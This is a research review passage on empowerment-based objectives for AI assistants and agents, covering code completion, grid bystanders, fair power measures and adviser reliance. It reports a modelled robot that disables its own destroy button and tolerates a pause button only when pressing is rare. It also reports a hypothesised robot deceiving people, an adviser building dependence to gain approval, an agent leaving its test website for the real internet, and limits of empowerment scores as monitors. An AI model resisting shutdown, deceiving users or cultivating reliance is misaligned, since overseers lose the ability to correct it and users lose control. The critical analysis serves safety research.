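Myers and colleagues did not test ESR with real people, who may behave differently from an imitation-trained partner. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to an independent follow-up of the grid experiments. They trained assistants with both empowerment and goal inference on 400 randomly generated 5 × 5 layouts, with simulated people who plan the shortest path to a goal and receive a new goal whenever they arrive. They mainly studied what happens to a bystander, so their experiments don't check AvE's success rates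 or ESR's advantage over other methods.

Yang and colleagues describe earlier assistance of this kind as focused on simulated users. That fairly describes the work on ESR but leaves out the 20 people who played *Lunar Lander*. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) later applies the same basic idea to language-model assistants.

Research on shared control has taken other approaches. According to the overview in *SAPS* (2026), classical systems infer the operator's intention and then arbitrate between the operator's commands and the machine's. One such system compares the directions of the two commands to check whether the machine has inferred the intention correctly. Newer systems use generative models. For example, *To the Noise and Back* adds a limited amount of noise to the operator's command and then removes it with a diffusion model.

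Reddy, Levine and Dragan pointed out in 2022 that an interface that maximises information alone also has the relabelling problem. If a designer randomly reassigns the keys of a controller, the user's commands carry exactly as much information about the next state as before. Their solution adds a second information term, between the state and the user's command. It assumes that people give noisier commands when an interface is unintuitive, so a scrambled controller would score lower. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* notes that measuring whether people attain their goals would detect the scrambling without this assumption.

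Studies of real operators provide better evidence on how it feels to share control. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), 24 people used an assistive robot arm to grasp objects, with different amounts of goal-directed help from the robot. More robot autonomy reduced their sense of agency, the feeling that they were causing the arm to move. The paper also cites an earlier study in which users could adjust how the system combined their commands with its own. Even after trying the best-performing setting, they chose settings that performed worse.

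These findings support the motive behind AvE and ESR, since people seem to value control for its own sake and will give up some performance to keep it. But they don't show that an empowerment objective gives people that control. The arm study varied how much a goal-directed robot did and included no assistant trained to increase the person's control. In the lander study, the copilot improved landings by taking over part of the steering.

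## How are these objectives applied to language models?

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), based on the text so far. To apply reinforcement learning, researchers usually treat this text as the state and the model as the policy. An action can be a single token or something longer, such as a message, a command or a block of code.

Empowerment can't be applied to language models unchanged, because the text records every action. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each ten-token sequence produces a different text, so counting reachable states gives 156 bits regardless of the preceding text. The same problem arises with a sensor that records every past action. Gibberish counts as much as a working program, so a method for language models must specify which differences between texts matter.

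### Stopping before a decision

A coding assistant's suggestion often starts well and then makes a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. *Empower*, the method in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trains the assistant to stop before the code becomes hard to predict. It needs only a collection of finished programs:

1. Cut a program at a random point.

2. Ask a language model how probable the real continuation is. The model sees the code before the cut but not the problem that the program solves.

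3. Keep the longest piece of the continuation that stays under a threshold η:

$$i^*=\max\{\,i:\;-\log_2\hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid \ell_{1:n})<\eta\,\}$$

4. Fine-tune the assistant to write that piece and then stop.

Here ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the tokens before the cut, and π̂ is the language model's probability. Suppose the program is

```python
def summarise(scores):
    total = 0
    for s in scores:
        total += s
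    return total / len(scores)
```

and the cut comes after `for s in`. With some invented probabilities, the calculation goes like this:

| Next piece | Its probability | Probability of everything so far | Bits so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| `scores:` | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| `total += s` | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| `return` | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| `total / len(scores)` | 0.40 | 0.34 | 1.56 |

With η = 0.32, the assistant learns to write everything up to `return`, leaving the programmer to decide whether the function should give the average, the total or something else. With η = 4, a suggestion needs a probability of only 6.25%, so the assistant would learn to fill in the average too.

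The justification is based on the programmer's effective empowerment. Their next token can't carry more information about the later text than the token's own entropy. If nearly everyone would write the same thing, writing it gives the programmer almost no influence, so the assistant can write it instead. Empower estimates the entropy from a single sample, the text that the program actually contains.

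### Is predictable text a safe thing to hand over?

Entropy gives only an upper bound, so text can be hard to predict without mattering. For example, a variable could equally well be called `s`, `x` or `score`. If the model stops there, the programmer only has to type a little more.

The opposite error is more serious. Suppose that 95% of programmers would write `<` at some point in a program and 5% would write `<=`. The choice has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, but for the 5%, whether the program works may depend on it. Most of the training programs have `<` there, so the assistant learns to write it for everybody. The programmer can reject the suggestion, but only after noticing the problem.

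Predictability measures how much programmers differ at a given point in the code, not how much the choice matters to the programmer who is typing. It approximates the latter reasonably well for boilerplate but poorly when the programmer needs something unusual. The training also includes no check of whether the programmer's next choice has more influence than the text the assistant wrote for them.

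### Simulated and real programmers

In the simulated tests, a second language model played the programmer. It accepted or rejected each suggestion and then added up to ten tokens of its own. The test set had 554 competitive programming problems, and a program counted as a success only if it passed every test case. The table compares Empower with an assistant fine-tuned to write the next 20 tokens, and with the best of all the baselines in the full results:

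| Assistant | Simulated programmer | Empower | 20-token baseline | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 17.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 10.1% |

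The paper's abstract reports an average increase in success of 192% over a supervised fine-tuning baseline. Only the first row matches that figure, with an increase of about 191% (from 9.7% to 28.2%). The average increase over all six rows is 107%. The first row's baseline is also weak, because the same assistant reached 17.0% without any fine-tuning. Against the best baseline, the gains range from 10% to 151%, and the smallest is well within the margin of error.

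Empower still came first in every row, which is decent evidence that its stopping rule helped these simulated programmers. However, the model that played the programmer had also written the training programs, so the assistant trained on code from the same model it later assisted. No baseline had the programmer working alone, so the results show how the assistants compare but not how much any of them helped.

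In the study with people, 18 participants each worked on one of two Python problems. They spent 25 minutes without an assistant and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One was Empower with η = 4, the permissive threshold, and the other was the same Llama model with no fine-tuning and a limit of 20 tokens per suggestion.

In 14 of 18 cases (78%), participants said they would rather use Empower. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives 0.031. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's. Empower made fewer suggestions (208 per person against 333), and they were about half as long.

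After accepting a suggestion, participants deleted 9.6 characters on average with Empower and 12.9 with the baseline. Empower's suggestions were shorter, so there was less to delete, and the difference doesn't show that its text was more accurate. The study supports the modest conclusion that people like an assistant that interrupts less and writes less at a time. It doesn't report whether participants solved more problems, and it can't separate the effect of the stopping rule from that of fine-tuning on code.

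*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether assistants leave decisions to their users. It has 500 simulated queries for each of six behaviours, such as asking clarifying questions, correcting misinformation and deferring important decisions to the user. Another language model marks the answers. Across 25 models, the average score for each behaviour ranged from 24.2% for asking clarifying questions to 42.1% for respecting a user's unusual values.

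The benchmark doesn't compute mutual information, and Sturgeon and colleagues warn against using it as a training target. One reason for caution is that a model can do well on some of the measured behaviours and poorly on others. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest on respecting unusual values.

### Measuring an agent's own control

A language model can also act as an agent that clicks on web pages or calls software tools. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measure how much such an agent controls, hoping to judge its ability without writing a test for every task. Their score is the effective empowerment of a single action, averaged over the states the agent visits.

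Different texts can describe the same state, so a method that counts strings would wrongly treat "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as two outcomes. The estimator, EELMA, first turns each observation and action into an embedding, using a pretrained text encoder that it fine-tunes. As in ESR, it then trains two InfoNCE scores, one with the action and one without, and uses the difference between them as its estimate.

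Song and colleagues tested their estimator, EELMA, on a text version of a small grid and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. Both are small enough to calculate empowerment directly, and the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values. When the researchers randomly reworded the observations, direct counting was off by 0.30 bits on the grid, while EELMA was off by 0.05 bits.

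The researchers then compared empowerment with task performance. On the grid, agents' empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 when they could no longer reason step by step before acting, and their rewards fell too. They also tested four models on four sites in WebArena, a set of working copies of websites. The rank correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.83 to 0.94 on three sites, but there was no clear relationship on the shopping site, where the tasks required reasoning about prices as well as navigation. Pooled over all four sites, the correlation was 0.39, compared with at most 0.16 for simple measures of diversity, such as how many states an agent visits.

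The exceptions show that an agent can have a high empowerment score without being capable. One model, Qwen, often left the copy of Reddit for the real internet, which gave it many new pages to reach but didn't help with its tasks. In a customer-service test, smaller models called tools that didn't exist. Each invalid call produced a different error message, so the action predicted the result and the score went up. In the retail part of that test, where every model failed at least 93% of the tasks, weaker models had higher empowerment than stronger ones.

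The theory does little to rule this out. Song and colleagues motivate their hypothesis with the theorem from the ESR work, which gives no useful guarantee at realistic discount factors. The case for the measure therefore rests on the correlations, which come from a few models.

They also suggest using the score to notice when an agent gains access to something important. In one test, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use a shop's administration panel. Typing valid credentials scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. (The true value can't be negative, so the second figure shows the error in the estimate.)

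However, the score can miss actions that an agent takes consistently, which limits its use as a monitor. It compares what follows an action with what usually follows from that state under the same agent. If the agent logs in every time it sees the password box, logging in adds no information, and its true score is zero. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 runs, so there was still some variation to detect, but the login would stand out less if the agent succeeded more often.

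### Different attempts at the same problem

The third use is closest to skill discovery. For problems with a checkable answer, researchers often let a model try several times. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 75% chance of solving it at least once in two attempts. Training for correctness can make a model settle on one answer to each problem, which pushes its chance of success on each attempt towards 0 or 1, so further attempts add little.

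Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, address this by making the attempts different on purpose. They put a label such as "Strategy 3" in front of the question, and the number is the latent variable z. As in DIAYN, training draws z at random and rewards behaviour that depends on it. The reward for a response y to question x, with N strategies, is

$$r=\sum_t\ln\frac{p(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})}{\frac1N\sum_{z'}p(y_t\mid x,z',y_{<t})}$$

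This reward has the same form as the DADS reward, with the next token in place of the next state. The model also gets a reward for correct answers. At test time, it makes one attempt with each strategy.

This reward can be much larger than the mutual information between strategy and response, which Shah and colleagues describe it as estimating. With five equally likely strategies, the mutual information can't exceed ln 5, or 1.61 nats, yet the reward averaged 8.05 in one successful run. The formula gives all strategies equal weight at every token, even when earlier tokens have already made clear which one the model is using. A response in Spanish can therefore keep earning reward with every word. In one run, Qwen's strategies included answering in Spanish, in Chinese and in programming syntax.

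### Why different strategies can raise pass@k

Suppose one strategy solves a problem 80% of the time and another solves it 20% of the time. Their average is 50%, but trying each once succeeds 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 84% of the time, compared with 75% for two attempts at 50%. For the same average, unequal success rates on a problem always give a higher pass@k than equal ones.

Different text isn't enough, however. If the English and Spanish answers each succeed half the time, the two attempts still give 75%, although the language identifies the strategy perfectly. The paper's theorem therefore assumes that a strategy's success rate differs from the original model's by at least η times the distance between their response distributions. (This η has nothing to do with Empower's threshold.) It also assumes that the strategies together average out to the original model. Then

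$$1-e^{-k\eta^2I^2/(2\varphi(k)^2)}\;\le\;\frac{\text{pass@}k_{\text{new}}-\text{pass@}k_{\text{old}}}{1-\text{pass@}k_{\text{old}}}\;\le\;1-e^{-kI/(4(1-u)^2)}$$

The middle term is the share of the original model's failures that the strategies remove. I is the mutual information, u is the highest success rate of any strategy, and φ(k) depends only on k (about 2.0 for five attempts). With η = 0.5 and the maximum information for five strategies, the theorem guarantees that the strategies remove at least 33% of the failures, but this guarantee vanishes as η approaches zero.

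### What UpSkill achieved

The main tests used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with 2,000 problems for training and 500 for testing. The table gives pass@5, with the success rate of a single attempt in brackets:

| Model | Original | Correctness reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 86.0% (53.4%) | 89.8% (58.5%) | 93.0% (64.7%) |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 90.4% (77.0%) | 93.2% (84.2%) | 94.0% (78.0%) |
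| R1-Distilled-Qwen 1.5B | 70.4% (31.2%) | 75.6% (36.2%) | 60.6% (20.4%) |

Adding the information reward clearly helped Qwen. With it, Llama solved four more problems out of 500 than with the correctness reward alone, but its accuracy on single attempts fell by 6 percentage points. The smallest model did worse than it did without training. These results come from the best of several runs and exclude runs that collapsed, often because the strategies had become different kinds of gibberish.

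The theorem doesn't explain Qwen's gain, because it assumes that the average over strategies stays the same as the original model. The success rate of a single attempt rose by 11 points, and the main runs had no penalty for moving away from the original model. Runs without any correctness reward are better evidence for the information reward. They raised pass@5 from 86.0% to 91.2% for Qwen and from 90.4% to 91.2% for Llama, though the researchers had to stop both runs before training collapsed. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) describes similar instability with other rewards that don't require known answers, such as agreement among a model's attempts.

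A simpler remedy may sometimes work just as well. In a small arithmetic puzzle, training for correctness alone gave 79.3% on both pass@1 and pass@5. Adding the information reward raised pass@5 to 89.7% but cut pass@1 to 39.0%. When Shah and colleagues instead penalised the model for drifting from its starting point, with no information reward, pass@5 was 94.4% and pass@1 was 91.7%.

The learned variety also did not carry over to other tasks. On a coding benchmark, models trained on maths with the information reward generally did no better than those trained without it, and Llama fell below its original score.

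In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) try to get variety without damaging the final model. They train separate explorer models with a novelty bonus, keep only their correct, good-quality answers, and use those to train a student that never receives the bonus. They report that the student gains more from extra attempts. *State2State* (2026) instead uses goal-reaching, training agents to operate a phone until the screen matches a target image, with no written instructions.

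## Whose control should an assistant increase, and does more control mean getting what one wants?

ESR and Empower train an assistant to give a person's choices more influence over what happens. People usually value influence because it helps them get what they want, but mutual information doesn't depend on what anyone wants. An assistant can also raise one person's influence by reducing someone else's.

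### Influence without success

Suppose a drinks machine serves coffee when someone presses the tea button, and tea when someone presses the coffee button. Nobody gets the drink they asked for, but the button still determines the drink, so the choice and the result share 1 bit of information, as they would if the machine worked.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* analyses a version with failures, which for the drinks machine would mean that nothing comes out one time in ten, whichever button the person presses. What the person wants and what they get then share 0.9 bits of information. Swapping the drinks leaves that figure unchanged but lowers the success rate from 90% to zero, so an assistant that maximises this information has no reason to prefer the original machine. A person can learn to press the other button, just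 as an agent can pick the skill that reaches a goal, but this is much harder if the machine has hundreds of functions.

The paper's term for the information between a person's goal G and the resulting path of states ξ is goal revelation. It compares this with capability, the probability that the person would reach a given goal if they pursued it. For N equally likely goals with an average capability x of at least 1/N, it proves

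$$\log_2 N-h(x)-(1-x)\log_2(N-1)\;\le\;I(G;\xi\mid s)\;\le\;I(A\to\xi\mid s)\;\le\;\mathfrak{E}(s)$$

The left-hand side is Fano's lower bound, which also applied when an agent pursued its own goals. The next two terms are goal revelation and the directed information from the person's actions to the path, and the last is closed-loop empowerment. For the working drinks machine, the left-hand side is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. For the swapped machine, x is zero and the guarantee disappears.

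So a high success rate guarantees information, and information requires influence, but neither holds in reverse. In another of the paper's examples, a person has four possible goals and three steps. An assistant can either let them flip one of seven switches per step, none of which matters to any goal, or freeze the switches and make the goals reachable. With the switches, the person has eight choices at each step, including doing nothing, which gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. With the goals, they can reach any of the four at any of the three steps, or reach none, which gives 13 outcomes and log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the switches, and the person reaches none of their goals.

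The guarantee requires that no path achieve two goals, that no goal be complete at the start, and that everyone see the full state. Capability depends on the assistant's model of how the person would pursue each goal, so the guarantee applies to the real person only as far as that model is accurate. It also covers only the goals on the list, and AvE and ESR were meant to avoid needing such a list.

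For goals that overlap, the paper derives a second bound from how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing and how often they would achieve one by chance. If these rates are 80% and 20%, outcomes carry at least 1.2 bits of information about goals. The paper suggests calculating this bound from a deployed system's logs to monitor whether users are losing power, but warns against training on it. However, the logs would have to record what each person wanted, and a designer with that record could report the two rates instead. The rates are also easier to interpret, because the bound can be positive even if people never succeed (0.32 bits when the chance rate is 20%).

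The measures often disagree even without swapped buttons or useless switches. In 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each, the state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in only 58% of them. Most of the disagreements were probably small, since the state with the highest goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment on average. The serious failures occur in environments where much of a person's influence is over things they don't care about or produces the wrong results.

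### When people want fewer options

Myers and colleagues, who developed ESR, give the example of a couple who give up other options by choosing to have a child. Potential empowerment falls when options close, so an assistant that maximised it would discourage this choice. The *Lunar Lander* copilot similarly hovered instead of landing when its bonus was too large.

Effective empowerment only partly fixes this. The assistant gains nothing from preserving options the couple never use, and the decision to have a child is itself an action with large effects. But ESR adds up influence over the whole future. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the couple's later choices would carry 1 bit a year without a child and half a bit a year with one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per year, the totals are 10 bits and 5 bits. The yes-or-no decision adds at most 1 bit, or nothing if the assistant can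 already predict it. The assistant therefore scores higher if the couple stay childless.

Different numbers could reverse the result, since a child also gives the parents' actions new effects. In either case, the couple's preference affects the score only through their behavior, so the assistant has no reason to respect it when a different life would give their actions more influence.

### Helping one person at another's expense

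Most research on assistants that empower people involves one person. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adds a bystander whom the assistant isn't trying to help. Its first environments are grids in which a user and a bystander each earn a reward for reaching the same star. They can stand on the star together, so they aren't competing for it. The assistant moves boxes and receives a reward based only on the user's options.

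The researchers tried four such rewards: an estimate of empowerment, AvE's variance proxy, the number of states the user can reach, and the entropy of those states. In one grid, the assistant blocked a hallway with a box under each of the four rewards, which gave the user more control and the bystander less.

The later version of the paper, with 400 random layouts, tests how common this is. It counts a bystander as disempowered if their empowerment is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. The table shows how often this happened, with 100 layouts in each row:

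| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box or freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two objectives could be due to chance in the first two rows, but not in the last two. Goal inference can therefore harm bystanders too, and can do so much more than empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant inferring the user's goal freezes the bystander because it treats the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment estimate already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so an assistant using it gains less from freezing them. The experiments did not test this explanation separately.

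In one of the layouts with the most disempowerment, an assistant that could only push boxes sometimes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on that goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner and the assistant left them there, because the user's goal was never in that corner. The bystander was no worse off than with no assistant, and this counts as disempowerment only because a random assistant would sometimes have freed them by luck.

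One remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this on 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly lowered the user's reward. Disempowerment was far more common in these layouts than in the main test, so the results may not be typical. This objective also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take.

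### A fair measure of human power

A plain sum also treats 10 bits for one person and none for another as equal to 5 bits each. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proposes a measure that favours the equal split and counts goals instead of information. Its authors, Heitzig and Potham, had presented earlier measures of this kind in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). The measure has four levels:

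1. The capability of person h to reach goal g is 1 if the current state already satisfies the goal. Otherwise it is the expected capability at the next step, multiplied by a discount γ_h, and it is zero if the run ends first:

$$C_h^{g}(s)=\gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_h^{g}(s')\big]$$

The expectation uses a model of how the person would behave if they had that goal, including their mistakes and their beliefs about other people.

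2. The person's individual power combines all the goals they might have:

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta},\qquad\zeta>1$$

Two goals that the person can certainly reach give 1 bit. The exponent ζ favours reliability. With ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham prefer, four goals with a 50% chance each count only as much as one certain goal, because 4 × 0.5² = 1.

3. Present human power combines the people:

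$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

With ξ = 1, two people with 5 bits each have a combined power of 4 bits. If one has 10 bits and the other has none, their combined power is almost zero.

4. Long-term power combines present and future steps:

$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big]$$

Here γ_r is the robot's discount factor. A larger η penalises periods of low power more heavily, and a larger ρ penalises uncertainty.

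The robot usually chooses actions that lead to a higher L, but it doesn't always take the one that leads to the highest L. Heitzig and Potham recommend this "soft" maximisation because the robot's model may be wrong and the formula may miss important aspects of power.

Most of the formula follows from axioms. For example, adding a goal that a person can't reach shouldn't change their power, and shifting power from a stronger person to a weaker one should raise the total as long as it doesn't reverse their positions. The axioms imply strong protection for the weakest. With ξ = 3, if one person loses their only bit of power, no gain to seven others who also have 1 bit each can make up for it. Readers who reject such strict limits on trade-offs will reject some of the axioms too.

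This measure detects the swapped drinks machine, because both capabilities are zero. It would also give weight to the bystander in the grids, though nobody has reported testing it there. It doesn't resolve the case of the couple. With ξ = 1, two parents with 3 bits each have a combined power of 2 bits. If a newborn counts as a third person with no power yet, the combined power falls to −0.3 bits, so the robot would favour childlessness unless later gains made up for the fall. Heitzig and Potham expect their approach to raise such questions of population ethics on a large scale.

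A designer also has to model a disaster as a lasting state, because the robot may otherwise prefer it to a good future. Each further step increases the sum in L, which makes the score worse. With one person, ξ, η and ρ set to 1, and γ_r set to 0.9, a long future with 3 bits of power at every step gives a sum of about 1.25. A run that ends at once in a state where the person has no power gives a sum of 1, which is a better score. If the powerless state instead continues for the rest of the run, the sum is about 10.

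### What the robot would do

Heitzig and Potham calculate the robot's behaviour in several small examples. In one, the robot limits the length of the menu of actions it offers a person, because people make mistakes. If the person is about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other option, the best menu for ζ = 2 has 19 options. The person picks the option they want only 53% of the time from this menu, compared with 95% from a menu of two. The robot is less prone to overwhelming people than one that maximises empowerment, but it still accepts a high rate of errors in return for more choice. A larger ζ would shorten the menu.

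The robot also asks for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and discounts each step by 1%, their capability is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once. It rises to 0.964 if the robot asks once and drops to 0.958 if it asks twice, so the robot asks once. The robot makes binding commitments when it can, because people plan better if they know how it will respond.

The robot's behaviour around shutdown is more worrying. In one example, it can enable or disable a pause button and a button that destroys the robot. For most settings it disables the destroy button, because destruction would permanently remove the help it gives. When a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without, the robot leaves the pause button enabled if it expects the person to press it in fewer than about one in 11 steps.

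Even that is probably too optimistic. The calculation uses y^(−ξη) for a person with y bits of power, but the objective as defined gives 2^(−ξηy). With the correct expression and ξη = 1, losing 10 bits makes a step count about a thousand times as heavily, and the robot would leave the pause button enabled only if it expected presses less often than about once in 1,000 steps. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it, but this example supports that expectation only for a robot that expects corrections to be rare or whose help makes little difference.

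Heitzig and Potham also hypothesize, without formal analysis, that the robot would tend to follow social norms and split resources equally, and that it might deceive people about how others will behave if accurate beliefs would lead to worse results for those people. The evidence so far consists of proofs and toy models, with no trained agents or tests with people. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach, and they plan a later paper on estimating the measures in larger environments.

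### Reversing the sign

Multiplying any of these objectives by −1 turns an assistant that increases people's control into one that reduces it. Both use the same algorithm and the same model of people, so progress in building one also helps build the other.

If the fair measure were reversed, a robot would gain most by taking power from people who already have little. With ξ = 1, taking one bit from someone who has only one adds 0.5 to the sum inside P, while taking one bit from someone who has 10 adds about 0.001.

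Heitzig and Potham have the robot plan for a small chance that it will become corrupted and start minimising human power. This gives it a reason now to keep people from depending on it. It doesn't protect against someone who deliberately builds a system to minimise human power.

### Losing control to an adviser

An assistant that only gives advice may also reduce a person's control, even if nobody designed it to. Oberman models a person who follows an adviser's recommendation in a fraction ε of rounds and otherwise does what they had intended. The fraction changes over time:

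$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t+\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Here κ is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. A driver who at first checks an assistant's directions may stop checking because the directions are usually right, and a year later may be unable to find the route alone.

Oberman measures the person's power as the value they can guarantee no matter what the adviser recommends. If the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, relying more on the adviser never raises this guarantee. In the simplest example, a person working alone would do a worthwhile task every round, but the adviser can direct them to an easier, worthless one. At ε = 0.4, the person can guarantee only 60% of the value they could get alone. They may do better than this, because a benevolent adviser could recommend the worthwhile task.

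An adviser rewarded for approval may have an incentive to build reliance. Suppose a message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 points now and raises ε, the fraction of the time the person follows the advice, from 0 to 0.01. If approval rises by one point per unit of ε, the adviser then gains 0.01 points in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.95 and reliance that doesn't fade, the later gains add up to 0.097 points in a 15-round session, which is less than the initial loss. In a 16-round session they add up to 0.102, so building reliance raises the discounted total. If the number of rounds is unlimited, the adviser's best policy is to build reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows the advice about 47% of the time, and then give the most helpful answers.

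A safety check before deployment doesn't prevent this, because it measures reliance before the conversation changes it. Resetting the adviser's memory every 15 rounds removes the incentive in this example, but someone who trusts the adviser from the start could still lose control within a session. A permanent cap on ε limits the loss of guaranteed value to ε/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.95, however, this bound is useful only if the cap is below 5%, because above that it exceeds the most the person could lose. Neither safeguard undoes harm that bad advice has already caused.

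ESR's score might not reflect this loss. Suppose an adviser names one of two doors, each equally often, and a person always goes through the door named. If the recorded state leaves out the advice, the person's action still carries full information about which room they enter, even though the adviser made the choice.

Oberman's results are mathematical, and the numbers in the example are illustrative, so they don't show how fast real users come to rely on advice. The model also assumes that people either obey or ignore a recommendation, but they might use it to make a better plan of their own, for instance by inferring from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead. It also leaves out changes in what the person wants and the loss of skills through disuse. Resetting the adviser's memory doesn't help a driver who has forgotten the way home remember it.
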